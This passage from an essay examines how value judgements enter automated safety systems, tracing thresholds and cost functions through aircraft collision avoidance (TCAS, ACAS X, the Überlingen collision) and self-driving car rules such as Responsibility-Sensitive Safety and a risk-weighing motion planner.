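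The complaint about arbitrariness still applies when a machine makes the decision, but it is now directed at the company's choice of threshold. Saying that the threshold was set "by weighing the harms" does not by itself justify it, because another company could weigh the same harms differently and be just as sincere. The company owes people an explanation of why it used this ratio and whose judgement the ratio reflects.

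### Learning principles from observed behaviour

One way to avoid writing down a ratio is to let the machine learn it from people. Kim and colleagues argue that observation can't supply the principles a machine should act on, because facts about what people do don't by themselves imply what a machine ought to do (the is–ought gap). They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to post racist messages because it imitated them accurately.

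Developers can't avoid value judgements by choosing better people for a machine to observe. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, and other studies in which irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists' intuitions as much as anyone else's. To decide which people or behaviour a machine should learn from, developers already need a standard of good behaviour, and they can't get that standard from the same data without arguing in a circle.

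Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid approach in which developers justify an ethical principle independently, the principle yields a factual test for each planned action, and observation shows whether the action passes. Facts about what people prefer may matter to the test, but they are not the source of the principle.

One objection is that a single extra premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", would bridge the gap between facts and value judgements. Adding the premise would make the argument valid, but it leaves open what facts could justify the premise itself.

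The best reply is that this demand would rule out every basic ethical premise, since by Kim and colleagues' own reasoning no set of facts could justify one. That includes the principles they prefer, which they explain briefly but do not try to defend in the paper. A premise about observation should therefore face the same test as theirs, which is whether there are good reasons for it. "Machines ought to copy whatever people do" fails badly, but "A machine that treats patients ought to weigh harms as well-informed patients would" is much more plausible, since the patients bear the harms. Anyone who accepts the second premise can get the number by studying what well-informed patients prefer. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that observation is not enough on its own, but it may provide most of what is needed once someone has defended a premise about whose preferences count and under what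 conditions.

Researchers can infer from people's behaviour how they weigh one kind of error against another. Suppose they find that emergency doctors treat a missed heart attack as 30 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. That ratio describes how the doctors behave. A hospital that copies it into its software also assumes that the doctors' habits are a good guide, and it should be ready to defend that assumption to its patients.

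Argument alone can't establish whether the ratio should be 30 or 60. Both are consistent and fit all the facts about the illness, and nothing in Rudner's premises or in signal detection theory supports one over the other. Argument also can't show what the builders of a particular system had in mind, which requires records of what they wrote down. Rudner offered an analysis of what accepting a hypothesis involves, but said that whether working scientists really make such judgements "cannot be settled from the armchair". He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form.

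## Design records from aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the decision rule of the older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer derives the decision rule by minimising an explicit cost function. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on both systems for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Its reports record many of the numbers its engineers used and some of their reasons for choosing them.

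*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces work on collision avoidance to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. After two more collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS compulsory. Large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry it worldwide.

### The hand-written rules of TCAS

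TCAS estimates the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft from the replies of their transponders. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left until the aircraft meet. If that time is below a threshold and the aircraft will be too close in altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

This calculation fails for aircraft that converge slowly. Two aircraft flying almost side by side, one nautical mile apart and closing at 0.01 nautical miles a second, have 100 seconds left, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. The engineers therefore added a correction that treats any aircraft within a certain distance as having no time left. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes many more such rules, with thresholds that vary with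 altitude.

Some of these rules contain value judgements. To choose between "climb" and "descend", TCAS predicts the vertical gap that each would produce. It picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, as long as that gives at least a minimum gap, even if crossing would give a wider one. This sometimes reduces separation in order to avoid an instruction that pilots are reluctant to follow because it sends them towards the other aircraft.

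Kochenderfer and his co-authors write that TCAS contains rules whose justification "has been lost". They don't list these rules, and because they were proposing a replacement, they had a motive to stress TCAS's faults. But if they are right, an engineer can read such a rule line by line and still not know what value judgement it reflects, which harm it guards against, or whether that harm still exists.

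### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and also handling a delayed Airbus at another workstation. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

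Both aircraft had TCAS. When they were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, they had 35 seconds left, which is the threshold for an advisory at that altitude. TCAS issued advisories for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Fourteen seconds later, its advisory to the Boeing changed to a faster descent. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

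When TCAS predicts the effect of an advisory, it assumes that the pilot will start to follow it within five seconds. The BFU states that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. But the rules for pilots did not clearly require compliance. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the Tupolev's operations manual ranked air traffic control above TCAS. The BFU counts these contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident, along with the late instruction, the crew's descent against the advisory, and management that tolerated having only one controller working at night.

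The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, for example from "descend" to "climb". Kochenderfer and colleagues concluded in a 2012 article that the aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was not complying and reversed the Boeing's advisory. Among other conditions, however, TCAS could tell the Boeing to climb instead only if it was already more than 100 feet above the Tupolev. The two aircraft were descending almost together, and for the first 20 seconds their recorded altitudes stayed within 128 feet of each other, which is the resolution of the recording.

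According to the BFU, these conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals so that pilots would continue to trust TCAS. The designers thus accepted some risk in encounters where one crew disobeys, in exchange for fewer confusing instructions in all the others. That may have been reasonable, depending on how often crews disobey. Engineers later changed the logic to handle cases where one crew disobeys.

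Pilots often disobey collision avoidance advisories. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, with much lower rates near the ground.

### From detection to lookup table in ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X describe how aircraft and pilots behave, assign a penalty to each bad event, and let a computer find the best action for every situation, rather than writing rules by hand.

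In flight, the first step is state estimation. TCAS keeps a single best estimate of where the other aircraft is. ACAS X keeps many possible positions and speeds, each with a probability, and updates them every second. If an encounter is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, a single best estimate leaves out the danger, while ACAS X's estimate still includes it.

The decision rule comes from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions made under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, costs, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the prototype described by Kochenderfer (2011), a state has five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the advisory now in force.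 Dividing each part into steps gives 8.7 million states.

The prototype has these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The negative cost in the last row is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger is over. Kochenderfer says that he chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", while keeping the cost of an alert low compared with the cost of a near mid-air collision. These costs are from a prototype, not the system that airlines now install.

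### What the costs imply

Let $p_0$ be the probability of a near collision if the system stays silent, and $p_1$ the probability if it alerts. Silence has an expected cost of $p_0$, and an alert has an expected cost of $0.01 + p_1$. If the system has to alert now or never, and the smaller costs are left out, it should alert only when

$$p_0 - p_1 > 0.01 .$$

The system therefore alerts only if doing so would cut the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. This rule adapts the earlier threshold formula to cases where acting reduces the danger without removing it. The system would alert to cut the probability from 3% to 0.5%, but not to cut it from 0.8% to 0.1%. In the second case, the accepted risk is one in 125.

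In a real encounter the system can also wait and alert later. To take this into account, the computer uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards. At that moment, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 if they are not. For each earlier state, the computer finds the cheapest action:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big] .$$

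Here $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$.

A simplified two-step example shows why the order matters. Suppose that in the later state, X, the probability of a near collision is 4% if the system stays silent and 1% if it alerts. Silence has a penalty of 0.04. An alert has a penalty of 0.02, made up of 0.01 for the alert itself and 0.01 for the remaining risk, so the computer stores "alert" and a penalty of 0.02 for X. Now suppose that one step earlier the aircraft have a 50% chance of entering X and a 50% chance of being safe. Waiting has a penalty of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If an alert at this earlier point would leave a 0.2% risk, its penalty is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, so waiting is better.

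The one-point rule leads to a different decision here. Never alerting would carry a 2% risk, and an early alert would cut this by 1.8 points, to 0.2%, so a system that had to decide now or never would alert. A system that can wait holds off, which leaves a risk of 0.5% instead of 0.2% but avoids the alert in half of such encounters.

The computer stores the expected cost of every available action in every state. The prototype's table takes up 263 megabytes, and a single processor core computed it in less than a minute. Once a second in flight, the system looks up the costs for every state the aircraft might be in, weights them by probability, and selects the action with the lowest total.

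Kochenderfer gives an example in which another aircraft climbs towards one equipped with the prototype. Fifteen seconds into the encounter, the expected cost is 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for "climb", so the system advises a descent. The 0.013 includes the cost of alerts that the system would probably give later, so it does not mean that staying silent has a 1.3% risk of a near collision. The prototype later strengthens its advice, and the aircraft pass 396 feet apart in altitude. In the same encounter, TCAS first advises a climb, then reverses it, and the aircraft pass 94 feet apart, which counts as a near collision.

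Changing the penalty for an alert changes how many near collisions the system allows. Kochenderfer tested a variant of the prototype, optimised to cope with errors in the model, on encounters generated from nine months of radar data. With a penalty of 0.01, which makes a near collision as bad as 100 alerts, the system alerted in 96.3% of encounters and 0.03% ended in a near collision. With a penalty of 0.1, which makes a near collision as bad as ten alerts, it alerted in 83.1% and 0.29% ended in a near collision. The higher penalty avoided 132 alerts per 1,000 encounters and allowed about 2.6 more near collisions, or one for every 51 alerts avoided. This fits the penalties, since 51 lies between ten and 100.

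Treating a near collision as only 100 times as bad as an alert is less callous than it may seem, because an alert can itself cause danger. Kochenderfer notes that frequent alerts can lead to collisions with a third aircraft and make pilots less willing to comply. The figure of 0.01 therefore mixes a prediction about future accidents with a judgement about how much inconvenience is tolerable, and someone who wants to challenge it can't tell how much each contributes.

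The costs also don't reflect how serious a near collision is. A near collision has a cost of 1 whether the aircraft hit each other or pass 90 feet apart, while a gap of 110 feet has no cost. None of the five parts of the state records how many people are on board, so the cargo aircraft at Überlingen would count as much as the passenger aircraft.

A system that uses a cost function still depends on assumptions about pilots. In the simplest version of the prototype, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The system therefore issues no first alert in the last five seconds, because under the model such an alert could not help and would still add a cost of 0.01. If the model includes some chance of a faster response, the system alerts later into the encounter. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer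 warn that safety can suffer when pilots do not respond in the fixed way that earlier versions assumed, and they extend the method to uncertain responses.

### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team adjusted the costs before a flight test. The team produced nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. For each version, it simulated millions of encounters from a model of American airspace and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. It then ranked the faults it found, changed the costs and computed a new table.

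The first version issued fewer alerts than TCAS but almost five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty infinite for any second reversal in an encounter. Early versions also issued climb or descend advisories too often, so the team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty that grew with the change in vertical speed an advisory required.

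The optimiser will accept an event with a high cost if that prevents something worse, but it will never accept one with an infinite cost. Because a second reversal has an infinite cost, the system can never reverse its advice twice, even to prevent a certain near collision. The team evidently judged that repeated contradictions do more harm than good, and it encoded this judgement as a prohibition rather than a finite cost.

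The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system in use divided by the probability without it.

| Near collisions, as a share of those expected without any system | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the system (induced) | 1.62% | 0.809% |
| Not prevented by the system (unresolved) | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The two TCAS figures add up to 3.52%, slightly less than the published total. All the figures come from simulations that use a standard model of how pilots respond, so they do not measure how either system performs when a third of crews ignore it.

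Disruptive alerts, which require the pilot to climb or descend, fell by 28%. Holland and colleagues give two figures for the fall in the overall alert rate, 59% in the abstract and summary table and 50% in the text of the results. The 59% figure is more likely to be right, because alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. If these three groups cover all the encounters, the overall fall must be at least 52%.

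The team required each version to match or beat TCAS on every measure, although the final version strengthened its advisories 6% more often. Holland and colleagues attribute this increase to starting with the mildest advice that seems safe. The requirement protected pilots and passengers from a system that performed worse than TCAS, but it also made TCAS's performance the standard for its successor. Old trade-offs, including any whose justification had been lost, could survive in the targets even after the rules containing them were gone. Magnus calls this kind of persistence value inertia.

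### Near collisions that the system causes

An induced near collision is one that would not have happened without the system, such as when an advisory sends one aircraft into another's path. An unresolved near collision would have happened anyway. The prototype's cost function assigns both a cost of 1, but Holland and colleagues report, without giving a reason, that induced near collisions typically receive more attention in the safety analysis.

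Induced near collisions get extra attention partly for practical reasons. Each one points to a specific piece of advice that engineers may be able to correct, and pilots who hear of one may stop following advisories. The practice also matches a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many people think it is worse to kill someone who would otherwise have been safe than to fail to save someone already in danger, even if the same number of people die.

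The distinction matters when designers have to choose between two versions. Out of every 10,000 near collisions that would happen without a system, ACAS X fails to prevent 67 and adds about 81 new ones, for a total of 148. Suppose that an alternative version failed to prevent 20 and added 120, for a total of 140. A designer who counts all near collisions equally would choose the alternative. If an induced near collision counts $w$ times as much as an unresolved one, ACAS X is better when

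$$67 + 81w < 20 + 120w ,$$

that is, when $w$ is more than about 1.2. Even a slight preference against causing harm would therefore reverse the choice.

One argument for counting them equally is that passengers don't know in advance which kind of encounter they might be in. If everyone faces similar odds, the lower total makes everyone safer. This argument weakens if the risks fall on different people. A version that protected airliners by sending them towards small private aircraft might have a lower total, but the people in the small aircraft could reasonably object that it had moved the danger onto them.

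ACAS X reduced both kinds of near collision, so the team did not face this conflict in the overall result. However, it reduced unresolved ones by more, so the induced share rose from 45% of the total under TCAS to about 55% under ACAS X. Someone who looks only at the risk ratio would see a large improvement and miss this shift.

### Asking experts to choose between designs

Few people can say directly how many alerts are as bad as one near collision. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, a master's thesis written with support from Lincoln Laboratory, Lepird (2015) infers the answer from easier questions. For each question, an expert sees the simulated results of two designs and says which is better, or that they are equally good.

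Each answer limits what the expert's ratio can be, as the hospital's choice between two detector settings did for its ratio, and further answers narrow the range. Lepird's method starts with a probability distribution that represents a guess about the weight of each measure, then updates it with the expert's choices. It allows for inconsistent answers and selects new pairs to compare that are likely to be informative.

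In a small test with two measures, the initial weights were 0.990 for near collisions and 0.010 for alerts. After an expert compared designs, the weights were 0.508 and 0.492. The weights apply to each measure after Lepird has scaled it against a target, so they show how much the expert cared about reaching each target. The nearly equal weights therefore do not mean that the expert thought an alert was almost as bad as a near collision.

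For the full system, Lepird tuned eight costs and used twelve measures of performance. He showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. They asked for improvements in measures 3 and 4, if necessary at the expense of measures 1 and 2, and for a better result on measure 12. The weights inferred from their choices changed in line with these requests, and the weight of measure 12 rose from 0.05 to 0.232. Measures 3, 4 and 12 then improved, while 1 and 2 hardly changed. Lepird cautions that further optimisation might have improved the results anyway, because he had no comparison run with the old weights.

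The list of those he consulted does not include passengers, people who live under flight paths or air traffic controllers' associations. Passengers may lack the knowledge to judge an alert sequence, but they bear most of the harm in a collision. Manufacturers and pilots also have their own interests, since manufacturers have to sell the product and pilots have to deal with every unneeded alert.

The thesis omits the names of the twelve measures to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities on "public trial". Measure 1 has a value of about 26 in a million, close to the near-collision rates in the small test. If measures 1 and 2 are safety measures, the experts were willing to give up some safety for better performance elsewhere. They may have had good reasons, since they thought both measures were already better than expected. But readers of the thesis can't confirm what the experts traded, so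 the exercise made the judgement clearer to the engineers but not to the public.

The tuning paper has a similar gap. It reports which costs the team raised and what problem each change was meant to solve, but not the final values. Together, these records are good evidence of what the engineers worried about and how they responded, but much weaker evidence of whether the final balance is right, because the team measured success against TCAS and the preferences of people in the industry.

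### Easier to revise, harder to read

Holland and colleagues report that the latest version of TCAS, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. One reason is that the rules interact. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues mention a correction to one part of the logic that had unexpected effects elsewhere. With ACAS X, engineers can change a cost, compute a new table and load it onto aircraft without rewriting any code.

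Comparing six years with fifteen months exaggerates the difference, because the six years produced a validated standard and the fifteen months produced a prototype for a flight test. A new table still has to pass simulations and flight tests, and regulators and manufacturers have to accept it. The cost function makes the judgement easier to revise for those who already have the authority, but it gives pilots and passengers no new way to ask for a change.

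The drawback is that nobody can read the decision rule itself. The 2010 report warned that engineers might not be able to understand the new logic directly, and that the safety community would have to gain confidence in the method that produces it. Engineers can still plot the recommended action for selected situations. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed that when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action may be to delay the alert until it is clearer which will end up above the other.

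TCAS and ACAS X are therefore hard to understand in different ways. An engineer can follow each step of TCAS but may not be able to find out its purpose. The purposes of ACAS X can be read from a short list of penalties, but the engineer has to run simulations to see what behaviour they produce.

Compressing the table makes the logic even harder to inspect. Kochenderfer mentions neural networks as one way to represent such a decision rule. Researchers have since trained networks to approximate the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, to save memory. The approximated costs contain errors, which matter when two actions have almost the same cost. In the encounter described above, "descend" had a cost of 0.012 and no alert had a cost of 0.013, so an error of little more than 0.001 could have changed the advice, and checking the original table would not reveal it.

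### Deployment up to 2026

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, gained approval for European airspace in March 2025, and that airlines are replacing TCAS with it as they renew their avionics. The trade publication AIN (2026) still describes TCAS version 7.1 as the latest standard for installed systems. Both systems will be in use for years, and their designers made them able to coordinate advisories, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

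A collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in 2025 brought collision avoidance back to Congress. A bill called the ALERT Act would require a version called ACAS Xr on certain helicopters and similar aircraft around the busiest airports (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). The *ALERT Act* (House Armed Services Committee, 2026) would also require the process to include representatives of airlines, manufacturers, and controllers' and pilots' unions, among other groups. This would give controllers a more explicit role than they had in Lepird's consultation.

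The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, objected in a letter to the committees that the bill would leave many of the board's recommendations undone (NTSB 2026). For example, the board wants the FAA to lower the altitude below which ACAS Xa gives no advisories, but it points out that the bill requires only an evaluation of whether that is feasible.

This altitude is also a threshold, although it is not one of the prototype's costs. Close to the ground, an instruction to descend can itself cause a crash, and pilots are less likely to comply with any advisory. But withholding advisories leaves aircraft without this protection near airports, where traffic is dense. Where to set the limit depends on how many hazardous or unneeded advisories the FAA would accept for each collision prevented.

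## Formal models and simulations of rules about harm in driving

The cost function of the ACAS X prototype does not include the number of people on board each aircraft. Designers of driving software have more reason to consider who is at risk, because some people on a road are much better protected than others and a small change in a car's position can shift risk from one person to another. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of an automated car passing between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but endangers the cyclist.

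Some engineers deal with choices about harm by writing rules for careful driving and proving what follows from them. Others put everyone's risk into a cost function and test it in simulated traffic.

### A formula for the distance between two cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. The aim is that a car following the rules never causes a crash. It could still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

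RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others have not given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

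Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

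Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m before braking and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the minimum distance to 22 m.

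The mathematics is equally valid for both distances, so it doesn't determine which one a car should keep. The shorter one lets more people travel. If cars are 4.5 m long, a lane can carry about 2,700 cars an hour with gaps of 22 m and about 1,600 with gaps of 40 m. But if worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² and it keeps only 22 m, it can hit the front car at 12 m/s (44 km/h). The people in the front car share this risk, although they did not help choose the figure of 6 m/s².

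The assumption about the front car involves a similar trade-off. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 m less than the formula allows for, and there may be a crash. The rear car could guard against this by assuming no limit on the front car's braking, but it would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and, in the example with weaker brakes, keep a gap of 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that "reasonable" assumptions are a compromise between safety and the flow of traffic. They argue that regulation should set the figures, because they determine what road users may assume about each other.

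"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets a safety target that contains a value judgement. It puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assumes that society will accept self-driving cars only if their rate is a thousand times lower. Demonstrating such a rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require driving them again. This is one of the paper's main reasons for preferring proof to testing.

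### What the proof covers

The proof shows that a car that starts at a safe distance and responds properly never hits the car in front. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has time $\rho$ to respond, and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe distance is just long enough for this. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes safe again, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

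Outsiders can check a published formula. Thusitha Parakrama, who worked for a car-parts company, found a small error in the original derivation and reported the error on LinkedIn, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected it. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions between cars driving one behind the other. They also generated code from their formal model so that crashes in simulation could expose errors in an unproved version.

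No such check can show that real cars will behave as the proof assumes. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This claim depends partly on what RSS counts as causing an accident. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum and the rear car hits it despite responding properly, the rear car is not responsible under RSS. The guarantee still holds in this case, even though people in both cars may be hurt.

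### RSS in a logic of obligation

A set of rules can also have unintended consequences. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) translates parts of RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to look for them. Engineers normally verify software with logics that describe what must or might happen. These logics are a poor fit for obligations because whatever must happen does happen, whereas drivers often fail to do what they ought to do.

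One version of deontic logic applied to driving gives every possible future a numerical value. A car ought to bring something about if all of its best available actions guarantee it. For example, a car behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane if overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it has a new obligation to get back into its lane. The logic doesn't supply the values, so a designer still has to judge which futures are better.

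The translation exposed several problems. For example, the rule against hitting someone from behind, taken literally, still applies when a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car. No controller can meet that obligation, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reworded the rule to forbid a car from causing a rear-end collision when it could avoid doing so.

A first translation of the right-of-way rule required each car either to hold back or to have the right of way from everyone else. A car that slides into a junction on a wet road can no longer hold back, so its remaining obligation is to make everyone else give way. The researchers replaced this rule with a duty of the whole group to let somebody go and a duty of each car not to proceed without the right of way. That version is hard to reconcile with a further rule, drawn from the text of the RSS proposal, that a car changing lanes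 should not wait for a perfect gap. A car can have both obligations only if its best action leaves open a future in which it proceeds without the right of way, which its later choices must then rule out.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious finding concerns crashes between other people. To keep the calculations manageable, a car using RSS assesses its relation to each other car separately. RSS therefore does not cover collisions between two other cars, even if the car using it helps cause them, for instance by braking repeatedly until the driver behind does the same and is hit by a third car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read this as permission not to refrain from contributing to such a crash, which in their logic is equivalent to permission to contribute to it. A defender of RSS could reply that leaving a case out of a calculation is different from permitting it, but either way the people in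 the other cars are unprotected unless another rule covers them.

They left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents because they found both too vague to translate. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) continues this work. It treats the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

### A planner that weighs everyone's risk

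*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) puts the judgement about harm into a cost function. The planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then carries out the first step of the path with the lowest value of the cost function and repeats the process.

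The estimate of harm is the probability of a serious or worse injury, based on American crash data. It depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. But their scale treats two collisions as equally bad if they are equally likely to cause a serious or worse injury, even if one is more often fatal.

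The cost of the risk on a path has four parts:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average of everyone's risks, so minimising it minimises the total risk.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and represents equal treatment.
- $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. It gives priority to the person who could end up worst off.
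- $J_R$ is a discount for responsibility. If a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule, for example, part of that pedestrian's risk no longer counts towards the total. The discount is always below 100%, so the car never disregards anyone completely.

The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ set the importance of each part. In normal driving, the planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort. It rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk as long as another valid path exists. If none does, it compares paths using only the risk costs.

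An invented example shows how the weights can determine who is in danger. On path P, a cyclist has a risk of 4 in 10,000 and the car's passenger a risk of 1 in 10,000. On path Q, each has a risk of 3.5 in 10,000. In the same units, the average risk is 2.5 for P and 3.5 for Q, and the difference between the two people is 3 for P and 0 for Q. If the other parts are the same, the car chooses Q when $3w_E > w_B$, that is, when equality has more than a third of the weight of total risk. It then adds 2.5 in 10,000 to its passenger's risk to take 0.5 in 10,000 off the cyclist's.

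### Results in simulated traffic

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which doesn't calculate risk. The highest risks to the car were similar with their planner and the selfish one, but the highest risks to others were lower with theirs, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. They did not test the responsibility discount, because the other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

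In his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from a survey and tested each of the first three parts of the cost function separately. The table shows the harm from all simulated crashes, with each person's harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. "Everyone else" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
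| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The selfish planner caused only 2% more harm in total than the combined one, but more than twice as much to pedestrians and cyclists. This supports Hölzer's (2025) warning in *Enter Technico* that a system with fewer crashes overall may still shift harm from people in vehicles to more vulnerable road users.

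The planner that considered only the worst-off protected pedestrians and cyclists less well than every other planner except the standard one, probably because it ignores how likely each harm is. The planner that considered only equality protected them best. Compared with minimising total risk, it increased harm to the car's occupants by 5.42 and reduced harm to everyone else by only 0.08, because increased harm to other motorists offset most of the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists.

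Combining the principles had little advantage over minimising total risk. It lowered harm to pedestrians and cyclists from 1.58 to 1.50 but raised total harm from 14.90 to 15.21. These small differences may be due to chance, since there were few crashes even though some scenarios were designed to be dangerous.

The limit on acceptable risk made a larger difference. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the combined planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, while each group's share of the harm hardly changed. A limit ten times stricter brought the total back up to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, where a cautious car slows down or stops and simulated drivers who can't react may run into it. On a real road most drivers would brake, so the result is poor evidence against a strict limit.

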